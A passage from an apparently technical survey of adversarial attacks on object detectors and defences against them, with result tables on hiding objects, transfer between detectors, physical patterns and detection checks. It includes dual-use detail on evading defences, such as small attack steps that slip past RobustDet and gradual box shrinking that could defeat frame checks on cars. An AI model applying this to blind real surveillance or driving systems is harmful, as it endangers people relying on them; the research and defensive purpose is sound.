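x′ = M · x + (1 − M) · P

The mask M is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, and P is the pattern. P can take any colour, so a person would notice at once that the scenery was gone, but would still recognise the objects.

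Lian and colleagues optimised one pattern for each of 19 detectors on the COCO training images, for up to 50 passes through the data. Every pattern had to work on all images. Because the objects cover different parts of it each time, the attack cannot rely on any single region. They then tested every pattern on all 19 detectors with the COCO validation images. These are some of the results at an IoU requirement of 0.5, when each detector faced its own pattern:

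| Detector | Clean | Random noise as background | Own pattern as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 45.7% | 44.6% | 20.9% |
| YOLOv5x | 68.9% | 59.3% | 26.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 66.1% | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 59.4% | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| RetinaNet | 55.6% | 45.4% | 36.8% |
| TOOD | 61.9% | 53.0% | 46.3% |

The noise column matters because removing the scenery lowers the score by itself. On YOLOv5x, noise lowers the score by 9.6 points and the optimised pattern lowers it by another 33.2. On Cascade R-CNN, the corresponding drops are 11.4 and 9.5 points, so comparing the attacked score with the clean one would make the pattern's effect look more than twice as large as it is.

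Most of the advantage disappears when the pattern comes from another model. The pattern made on YOLOv5n, the smallest model in its family, reduces YOLOv5x to 56.5%, which is 2.8 points lower than with random noise. That is about a twelfth of the extra drop caused by YOLOv5x's own pattern. A pattern therefore does not always transfer well, even between models that have the same developers and general design.

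However, of the 18 patterns made on other detectors, YOLOv5n's did the least damage to YOLOv5x. On average, the 18 patterns left YOLOv5x at 52.5%. The one made on YOLOv5l, the next size down, left it at 47.9%, still 21.8 points above the result of the direct attack.

RetinaNet, by contrast, falls to 36.8% under its own pattern, 36.9% under Faster R-CNN's and 36.2% under Cascade R-CNN's. These transferred patterns work as well as the direct attack, partly because the direct attack is weak. Judged only by the ratio of transferred to direct damage, RetinaNet would seem far more exposed to transfer than YOLOv5x, although the most damaging transferred pattern for each causes a similar loss beyond noise (9.2 points for RetinaNet and 11.4 for YOLOv5x).

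The objects still detected after the attack were mostly those surrounded by other objects, such as a phone in front of a person or passengers inside a bus. The attack can't change the pixels of neighbouring objects, so it has few pixels to change in these cases. COCO contains many such scenes, which limits how far mAP can fall.

No ablation removes the box term, as noted earlier, but the two versions of mAP offer a hint about how well the surviving boxes fit. The table shows how much of the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 remains on COCO's stricter measure:

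| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Own pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 74% | 85% | 79% |
| YOLOv5l | 73% | 82% | 65% |
| YOLOv3 | 73% | 79% | 68% |

Boxes fit better on images with noise than on clean images, perhaps because the hard edge between object and noise marks the outline. They fit worse under the attack than with noise, as expected if the box term worked. But this is weak evidence, because an attack on scores alone could have the same effect by suppressing the best-fitting boxes first. Repeating the attack with the weight of the box term set to zero would settle whether the term works.

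### Five attacks under the same limits

*Attack Anything* compares many detectors under one attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared several attacks under the same conditions, which is harder because published attacks use different software, datasets and numbers of steps. They allowed ten iterations and took all detectors from one library. Of the attacks in their survey, they could run five: TOG, DPatch, DPAttack, CAT and EBAD.

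DPatch and DPAttack place visible patches, to which the perturbation budget of 10/255 did not apply. CAT and EBAD are designed to transfer and compute a perturbation on several source models. In this test, the two sources were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the same detectors that served as victims. These are some of the results on COCO, with the TOG-vanishing figures from earlier included for comparison:

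| Attack | mAP, Faster R-CNN | mAP, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 52.8% |
| TOG, raising the whole training loss | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| TOG-vanishing | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| EBAD, two source models | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| CAT, two source models | 48.4% | 44.3% |
| DPatch | 54.4% | 50.7% |

The general version of TOG lowers mAP much more than the vanishing version, but it does not necessarily hide more objects. It can also lower mAP by moving boxes, changing labels and adding false detections, which the vanishing version does not try to do. Comparing recall would be a better way to tell which attack hides more objects.

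The limit of ten iterations also favours fast attacks. DPatch originally used up to 200,000, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more. Nguyen and colleagues defend the limit because a defender could notice thousands of queries. That is a good reason only when the attacker has to query the victim's model rather than a local copy.

They then used EBAD for all 49 pairings of seven detectors, on 500 COCO images. EBAD aims to change labels rather than hide objects, so the results concern transfer in general. The table gives the relative fall in mAP when the source and victim were the same, and the average over the six other sources:

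| Victim | Same detector as source | Other detectors as source |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The detector most affected by the perturbation made for it was least affected by those made for other detectors. A test with full access to a model therefore does not predict how well the model will withstand an attacker without that access. Sharing a ResNet-50 backbone usually helped perturbations transfer, but not always. RetinaNet lost 19.1% to a perturbation from Faster R-CNN, while FCOS and DETR, which have the same type of backbone, always lost less than 10%.

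In the largest test, Nguyen and colleagues tuned EBAD perturbations against RetinaNet and applied them to 23 detector versions. Some of these use more recent designs. GLIP and Grounding DINO also learned from images paired with text. Random noise of the same maximum size served as the baseline:

| Unseen victim | Noise | Two source models | Four source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
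| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

The figures are again relative falls in mAP. More varied source models made the perturbation transfer better to every unseen detector. The three newest designs lost the least. With two source models, noise alone would account for more than half of Grounding DINO's loss. With four, the smallest RTMDet lost 12.3% and one version of GLIP lost 13.6%, although Nguyen and colleagues write that the newer detectors all lost less than 10%.

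It isn't clear why the newer detectors resist the attacks better. They differ from the older ones in architecture, training data and size. They also differ more from the source models, which alone would reduce transfer.

Even these detectors were more vulnerable on small objects. With four source models, the version of Grounding DINO in the table lost 14.2% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels but only 3.5% on objects larger than 96 by 96. Box geometry may be part of the reason. If an attack moves a box sideways by 3 pixels, the IoU with its old position falls to 0.74 for a box 20 pixels wide but only to 0.97 for one 200 pixels wide. The figures by object size use COCO's stricter measure, and an IoU of 0.74 fails half of its ten thresholds.

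### Transformer detectors attacked directly

EBAD barely affected DETR even when it used DETR as the source. This could mean that DETR is robust or that EBAD is poorly suited to attacking it. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for the second explanation in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Their AFOG attack lowered the mAP of a DETR with the same backbone from 42.1% to 4.1%, also in ten iterations and with a slightly smaller budget of 8/255.

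AFOG adds a learned map A to the usual gradient attack. The altered image is

x′ = Clip( x + A · P )

where P is the perturbation and A gives each pixel a weight. All weights start at 1. At every step, the attack uses the gradient to update both P and A, so the perturbation grows where it affects the detector most. The loss measures how far the class and box predictions have moved from those on the clean image, so the attacker needs no labels.

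A second version, AFOG-V, treats the image as empty, like TOG-vanishing, which should leave only the push towards "no object". Yahn and colleagues tested both versions on 12 detectors, with full access to each:

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% |
| Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
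| EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% |

The hiding version did better on 11 of the 12 and never left more than 5.1%. Suppressing scores is evidently enough to ruin a transformer detector's mAP when the attacker has its parameters. In the survey's test of TOG, however, the general attack was stronger. Which goal is more effective therefore depends on the detector or on details of the loss, and neither study explains why.

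Size gave little protection. EVA has over a billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the smallest DETR, yet it kept only 4.1% under AFOG-V. Its size did slow the attack, from about one second per image to 54.

Learning the weights in A improved the attack by an average of 15.1% across the 12 models, compared with the same attack without the weights. Most of AFOG's strength must therefore come from the ordinary gradient steps. When AFOG failed, it usually left the main subject of the image intact. In two such images, the weights had settled on the wrong regions, including a distant person in one image.

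The comparison with other attacks is less reliable. Yahn and colleagues took most of the figures for other attacks from earlier publications, and many of those attacks had no access to the model under attack. They describe the background attack from *Attack Anything* as having almost no effect on Swin, listing 56.7% beside a clean score of 56.8% for their own Swin-L. But Lian and colleagues attacked a different Swin detector. On the stricter measure, that detector's score fell from 46.0% to 42.2% with noise and to 40.1% with its own pattern, which is a small effect.

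These results are compatible with the survey's, because a transformer detector's accuracy can collapse when the attacker has its parameters but drop only slightly under a perturbation made on another model. Patches may transfer better because they can change pixels by any amount, and the P3A patches described earlier did work against RT-DETRv2.

### What a camera removes

The attacks in the last two comparisons all changed the image file directly. A physical pattern has to be printed and then captured by a camera, and the printer, air, lens and sensor each degrade it.

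A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so it substitutes the nearest one it has. Distance also removes detail. A patch that is 100 camera pixels wide at 2 metres is only 20 wide at 10 metres, so each pixel averages what was a block of 5 by 5. If the patch has stripes one pixel wide at 2 metres, with brightness alternating between 200 and 50, the pixels at 10 metres alternate between 140 and 110, and the contrast falls from 150 to 30. Stripes 20 pixels wide at 2 metres would keep their full contrast.

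A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and beyond 90 degrees the camera can't see it. Lighting changes the patch's pixel values. Halving the light roughly halves the contrast unless the camera compensates, and glare can push the bright parts to the maximum pixel value, erasing the differences between them.

The usual remedy is to optimise for the average over many simulated conditions instead of one image:

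minimise the average over t of L( t(x′) )

Here t is a random change of scale, angle, brightness or noise. Nguyen and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation, and Thys and colleagues' random rotations and contrast changes are an example. The method makes the pattern less dependent on exact pixel values, but only under the simulated conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a large simulated benchmark of stickers on road signs did not include a check of how closely its images resembled real ones.

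A camera can destroy much of the fine detail in an adversarial pattern, as an ablation by Lian and colleagues shows. They displayed their background patterns on an LED screen, put an object in front and filmed it. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector found the object in 57.3% of frames when the patterns were made without the loss term that keeps neighbouring pixels similar, and in none when the term was included. An LED screen is a favourable medium for the attack because it involves no printing and supplies its own light.

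In the main test, the object was a bottle of cola. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found it, again at a threshold of 0.25:

| Victim | Random noise | Pattern made on YOLOv5n | Pattern made on TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 85.3% | 59.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 46.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.3% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Swin | 99.3% | 93.0% | 0% |
| FreeAnchor | 100% | 95.0% | 20.1% |

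Without a pattern, all five detectors found the bottle in every frame. The pattern made for YOLOv5n hid the bottle from that detector in every frame, but it worked far worse than random noise against Faster R-CNN. Noise hid the bottle from Faster R-CNN in more than half of the frames, so comparing the pattern only with the clean video would again have been misleading.

More surprisingly, TOOD's pattern hid the bottle completely from 16 of the 19 detectors when shown on the screen, although in the digital test it did less damage to YOLOv5x than any other transferred pattern except YOLOv5n's. The physical results are stronger overall because a single bottle surrounded only by the pattern is a much easier target than a crowded COCO scene, but this doesn't explain why the order of the patterns changed. The screen can show only one pattern at a time, so each needed its own recording, and small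 differences in position or light may have contributed. In any case, a ranking from digital tests can't be assumed to hold in front of a camera.

Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate here too. With other objects in front of the screen, YOLOv5 detected a person in 1.6% of frames at a threshold of 0.25 and in 13.2% at 0.15. For a car, the rate rose from 4.5% to 16.8%.

Lian and colleagues also rendered a car in a 3D program, where they could control the angle and light, and compared their background pattern with ACTIVE, a camouflage that covers the car itself. The background pattern hid the car from YOLOv3 in every frame, while ACTIVE hid it in only 1.7% of frames. But at a threshold of 0.25, ACTIVE had the lower detection rate on seven of the ten detectors. On SSD, for example, the rate was 18.1% with ACTIVE and 93.3% with the background pattern. When they rendered a person instead,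 SSD, Faster R-CNN, Swin and Cascade R-CNN detected the person in every frame under every attack. The claim that the background pattern transfers better than other attacks holds only for some detectors and objects.

Even a low detection rate per frame may not keep an object hidden for long. YOLOv3 found the bottle in 4.5% of frames in front of its own pattern. If frames were independent, the chance of missing it in 30 consecutive frames, about one second of video, would be 0.955³⁰, or 25%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so detections tend to cluster and the bottle would probably stay hidden for longer stretches. An alarm that needs only one detection would still go off eventually, but a system that requires several in a row might not. An average detection rate doesn't show how detections are spread over time, so the longest run of misses would be a more useful figure for a surveillance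 camera or a car.

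## Defences and what each one counters

Almost all the results so far come from undefended detectors. A defender can train the detector differently, limit how strongly its layers react to changes in the image, or check its output. Most of these measures do not protect scores and boxes equally well.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack loop inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the engineer first computes perturbations that raise the detector's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

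minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters and δ for a perturbation within the budget.

For a detector, L is the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels and found that they differ in size and often point in different directions. A perturbation computed from the sum is therefore a weak compromise, as in the combined attacks described earlier, and the detector learns less from it. Zhang and Wang instead compute one perturbation from each loss and train on whichever raises the total loss more.

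They tested this on SSD with PASCAL VOC images and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives mAP:

| Loss used to attack the training images | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Classification | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| Localisation | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Sum of both | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 40.8% |
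| Stronger of the two | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 44.9% |

Training on localisation attacks protected slightly better against classification attacks than training on classification attacks did, and the reverse also held. A defender therefore can't assume that training on attacks against scores is the best way to protect scores. Scores and boxes depend on the same backbone, and Zhang and Wang found that attacking the loss for one also damages the other.

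Later versions handle the conflict differently. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) caps each loss so that neither can dominate the sum. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) adds a perturbation computed from the objectness loss and trains on the strongest of the three perturbations. This method comes closest to training against the score term itself.

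### Why the backbone matters

Adversarial training of object detectors usually starts from a backbone pretrained on ordinary images. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) instead starts from one pretrained on attacked ImageNet images, then trains the whole detector adversarially, with a learning rate ten times lower for the backbone than for the rest.

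They measured mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on COCO, with a budget of 4 and 20 attack steps:

| Detector | Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% | 18.6% | 33.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3% | 25.5% | 40.5% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 61.9% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
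| DN-DETR | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8% | 18.4% | 43.6% |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1% | 27.7% | 43.8% |

The robust backbone improved the accuracy of both FCOS, a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a relative of DETR, on clean and attacked images, although neither recovered its original clean accuracy. A larger backbone with a smaller head improved accuracy further. The best version of FCOS reached 55.0% on clean images, 33.3% under the classification attack and 52.2% under the localisation attack.

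Adversarial training evidently counters attacks on boxes better than attacks on scores. The localisation attack almost destroys the undefended Faster R-CNN's accuracy, so weakness alone can't explain this difference. But the attack moves boxes in any harmful direction, so these results don't show how well adversarial training counters shrinking specifically.

In an ablation on VOC, much of the protection came from the backbone. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN had 32.2% accuracy with the full method and 30.0% when Li, Chen and Hu froze the robust backbone completely. When they trained the backbone at the normal learning rate, accuracy fell to 21.2%, about the same as with an ordinary backbone. Training at that rate had apparently erased most of the backbone's initial robustness.

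### A defence that failed when the steps got smaller

Li, Chen and Hu gave their attacker full knowledge of each defended detector, including its parameters and training procedure. They also retested earlier defences in this way, including RobustDet, which adds a small network that tries to recognise attacked images and adjusts the detector's convolutions accordingly. Its developers had reported 41.5% on VOC under a classification attack with a budget of 8. In the retest, which used the published code and parameters, it scored 0.7%, less than an undefended SSD.

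Both tests used the same budget, but the original attack took steps of 8 and the new one took steps of 2. Li, Chen and Hu found that the added network recognised only large perturbations, so several small updates could evade it. Published robustness figures can therefore depend on an attack setting unrelated to the theory behind the defence.

RobustDet did somewhat better when Chen, Monteuuis and Petit built a version for Faster R-CNN and trained it on street images. Its mAP under attack was 6.2%, compared with 0.18% for the ordinary model, but its mAP on clean images was 19.8% instead of 30.2%.

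### Limiting how far a score can move

A defender can also build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. A function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every image x and change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

Suppose a candidate box has a logit of 2, which gives a score of 0.88, and the logit can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance between the original and attacked images. If K is 1, an attack with a distance of 1.5 can lower the logit to no less than 0.5. The score is then at least 0.62, so the box still passes a threshold of 0.5. An attack needs a distance of at least 2 to push the score below that threshold. If K is 3, the guaranteed distance is only 0.67.

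The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change can together multiply it by 1,024, whereas ten layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) therefore rebuilds SSD from convolutions with a constant of 1. It keeps one standard pooling layer with a constant of 3, which triples the overall bound. SSD also compares an object's logit with the background's. An attack can move both, so the difference between them can change by up to √2 times the bound on the whole set of logits.

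The limit covers the class scores but not the final layer that predicts the boxes, which Lébé and colleagues left unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values. The design therefore limits the effect of the score term directly, but limits the effect of the box term only through the features that reach the box layer.

They trained two versions. LipSSD follows the strict design, and SLipSSD rescales the layers, which improves clean accuracy but loosens the bound. These are the values of mAP at an IoU of 0.5:

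| Images and L2 budget | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | TOG-vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |

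The box outputs held up better than the scores, although nothing constrained the box layer. Steadier features from the backbone probably explain this.

The perturbation budgets are small, however. A VOC image here has 300 by 300 pixels and three colours, or 270,000 values, so an L2 distance of 3 spread evenly changes each value by about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8 would give a distance of about 16. The KITTI images are larger, so a distance of 1 spread evenly changes each value by only 0.14. The near-perfect protection against TOG-vanishing on KITTI is therefore protection against extremely faint perturbations. At a distance of 3, LipSSD kept 64.9% under that attack and the ordinary SSD kept 1.6%.

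Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training on VOC, at a distance of 5. The combination added little to adversarial training against TOG-vanishing, a hiding attack. It kept 34.7%, compared with 33.1% for adversarially trained SSD and 7.3% for SLipSSD alone. The gain was much larger against relabelling, with 53.7% compared with 38.4%.

The attacker in these tests had access to the parameters and gradients of the constrained network. The design has no separate filter that an attacker could bypass, so this is a reasonable test of an informed attacker. Training takes about twice as long as it does for an ordinary SSD, but the trained detector runs at normal speed. The method doesn't yet extend to transformer detectors, because limiting the Lipschitz constant of their attention layers is an open problem.

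### Looking for contradictions in the class scores

Other defences leave the detector vulnerable but try to recognise attacks. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual class scores with a code that gives each class a string of bits. Any two strings differ in exactly half their positions. With four classes, the strings could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

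The network predicts each bit separately, so it can produce a string that fits no class. If it predicts 1110, decoding first gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. The closest valid probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the absolute differences add up to an error of 1. For the string 1111, the error is 0. A small extra network learns from clean images how large this error usually is at a given level of confidence, and the defence raises an alarm when the errors in an image differ too much from the usual pattern.

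This works well against most attacks but poorly against hiding. Görnhardt and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on VOC and report the AUC, the probability that an attacked image receives a higher alarm score than a clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. They also set the alarm so that it went off for 5% of clean images and measured how many attacks it caught:

| TOG attack | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
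|---|---|---|
| Inventing objects | 94.7% | 83.9% |
| Changing labels | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Hiding objects | 70.6% | 1.7% |

On street images from BDD100K, the alarm caught 1.9% of the hiding attacks, while random alarms would have caught 5%. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a hiding attack makes the network classify a candidate as background with high confidence. The class code includes "no object", so a successful attack on scores can produce a perfectly consistent string.

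Feature squeezing, an older method, runs the detector on the original image and on smoothed or coarsened copies, then compares the results. It did better against hiding, with an AUC of 83.5%, but it needs three times the computation and was worse overall because it failed on random noise.

The code covers only classes, so an attack can shrink a box without affecting it. Görnhardt and colleagues also did not report an attack that tries to keep the alarm score low. Their decoding step is differentiable, so an attacker could add the alarm score to the loss. So far, the results show only how well the alarm works against attackers who ignore it.

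### Comparing the output with other evidence

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare the detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes have an IoU above a set limit, such as 0.5. If N_det and N_seg are the numbers of objects found by the two models and M is the number of matches, their consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

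Suppose both models find the same ten objects, so C is 1. If an attack hides eight from the detector alone, C falls to 4/12, or 0.33. If it shrinks all ten boxes to half their width and height, their IoU falls to 0.25 and C to 0. The check can therefore detect the effects of both terms of the loss. But boxes shrunk to 80% of their width and height keep an IoU of 0.64 and still match.

An attack that hides the same objects from both models exposes a more serious gap. If both models miss the same eight objects, two matches remain and C is again 1. If both miss every object, the formula gives 0/0.

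The reported results are strong but mostly concern another kind of attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit attacked the models by raising their training losses, which produced many false objects on one of the best pairs. The AUC exceeded 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, pairs with similar backbones did best, because the attack disrupted both models but in different ways. Similar backbones could be a disadvantage against an attack that removes objects, since both models might miss the same ones. The check did detect a physical patch that hid traffic signs, but only in a single demonstration.

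They also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker damages both models and at the same time rewards agreement between their proposals before NMS:

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

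The informed attack raised consistency fivefold compared with the attack on the detector alone, but the AUC was still 95%. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit suggest a better loss might do more. Even a correct alarm doesn't restore the missing boxes, so a car would need a safe way to continue without them.

Another defence is to compare each frame's detections with those from earlier frames. This would reveal a car that disappears in the middle of the road, provided the detector had found it before the attack began. It could also reveal sudden shrinking. If distance is inversely proportional to box height, a car at 20 metres whose box halves in height between two frames seems to jump to 40 metres. At 30 frames per second, this would require a speed of 600 metres per second. But an attacker who shrinks the box by 1% per frame makes the car appear 7 metres farther away after one second, as if it were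 pulling ahead.

A check for plausible box sizes counters only box shrinking, because if the attack suppresses every detection, there are no boxes to check. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres should be 75 pixels tall. A box 8 pixels tall would imply a car 16 centimetres tall. The distance has to come from a source other than the box, such as radar. Subtle attacks would still pass the check. In the earlier ShrinkBox example, a car at 60 metres kept 92% of its box height, which implies a height of 1.38 metres, within the normal range for cars.

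Linking frames is not a defence alone, as the false boxes in the tracking study showed. The informed attack in the table did not target frame or size checks, so we can't assume its result applies to them. An attack that shrinks boxes gradually is an obvious first test of these checks.

### Certified protection against patches

The evidence for all the defences above comes from tests, and a stronger attack could overturn those results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given image.

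*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches by running a patch-resistant classifier over small windows of the image to mark where objects seem to be. If a marked region has no matching box from the ordinary detector, the system raises an alarm. If an object passes the certification test, the system will either detect it or raise an alarm under any patch of the stated size and position. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct box, and an attacker can still disrupt the system by triggering alarms. The defence also requires an additional classifier and raises some false alarms on clean images.

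*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is designed to recover the attacked object. It draws lines across the image, masks everything on one side of each line and runs the detector on every masked copy. If a patch lies to the left of a pedestrian, at least one copy should hide the whole patch but leave the pedestrian visible. The system then combines the boxes from all copies. Its certificate guarantees that some box will still cover a set share of the object, so it limits shrinking as well as hiding. The detector has to run many times, since ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, with each side masked in turn, would give 40 copies. A patch held against the body is harder to counter because a mask that covers it also covers part of the person.

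Both proofs apply even to an attacker who knows the defence, because they cover every possible pattern within the patch. They do not apply to a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, which a mask could remove only by covering the entire image.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of the results. A small change to the image can shift that median only by a limited amount. According to Lébé and colleagues, the method can guarantee both classes and box coordinates when the change stays within an L2 budget, but it used 2,000 runs for one detection. At 20 runs per second, a single image would take 100 seconds.

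### When the attack moves to the features

The tests of adversarial training, LipSSD, Hadamard codes and model comparison all used attacks with losses computed from the models' outputs. None included a feature-level attack such as *TransRPN* or OSFD, so how well these defences would work against one can only be inferred.

Adversarial training on output-level losses mainly trains the network to resist changes that its own head responds to. A feature-level attack can push other activations far outside their range in training, and the head may then react unpredictably. Adversarial pretraining of the backbone should help because it makes features more stable before any head uses them. Comparing two models' detections could miss an attack if the models share a backbone and a feature-level attack removes the same object from both. However, OSFD often leaves many new boxes around an object, which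 might make the attack easier to notice than if the object simply disappeared.

A defence that monitors only the features can miss an output-level attack. Suppose a box's logit is 10F − 8, where F is an activation with a clean value of 1. The clean logit is 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Lowering F by 0.25 reduces the logit to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the object is hidden at a score threshold of 0.5. This change would not trigger an alarm set to detect activation changes of at least 1.

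A Lipschitz limit on the backbone applies in both cases, since it caps how far the features can move whatever loss the attacker chooses. Whether the cap is tight enough depends on how strongly the head amplifies the remaining movement. Li, Chen and Hu have published their trained detectors, so running OSFD against those detectors would be a straightforward test of whether a robust backbone also protects against feature-level attacks.
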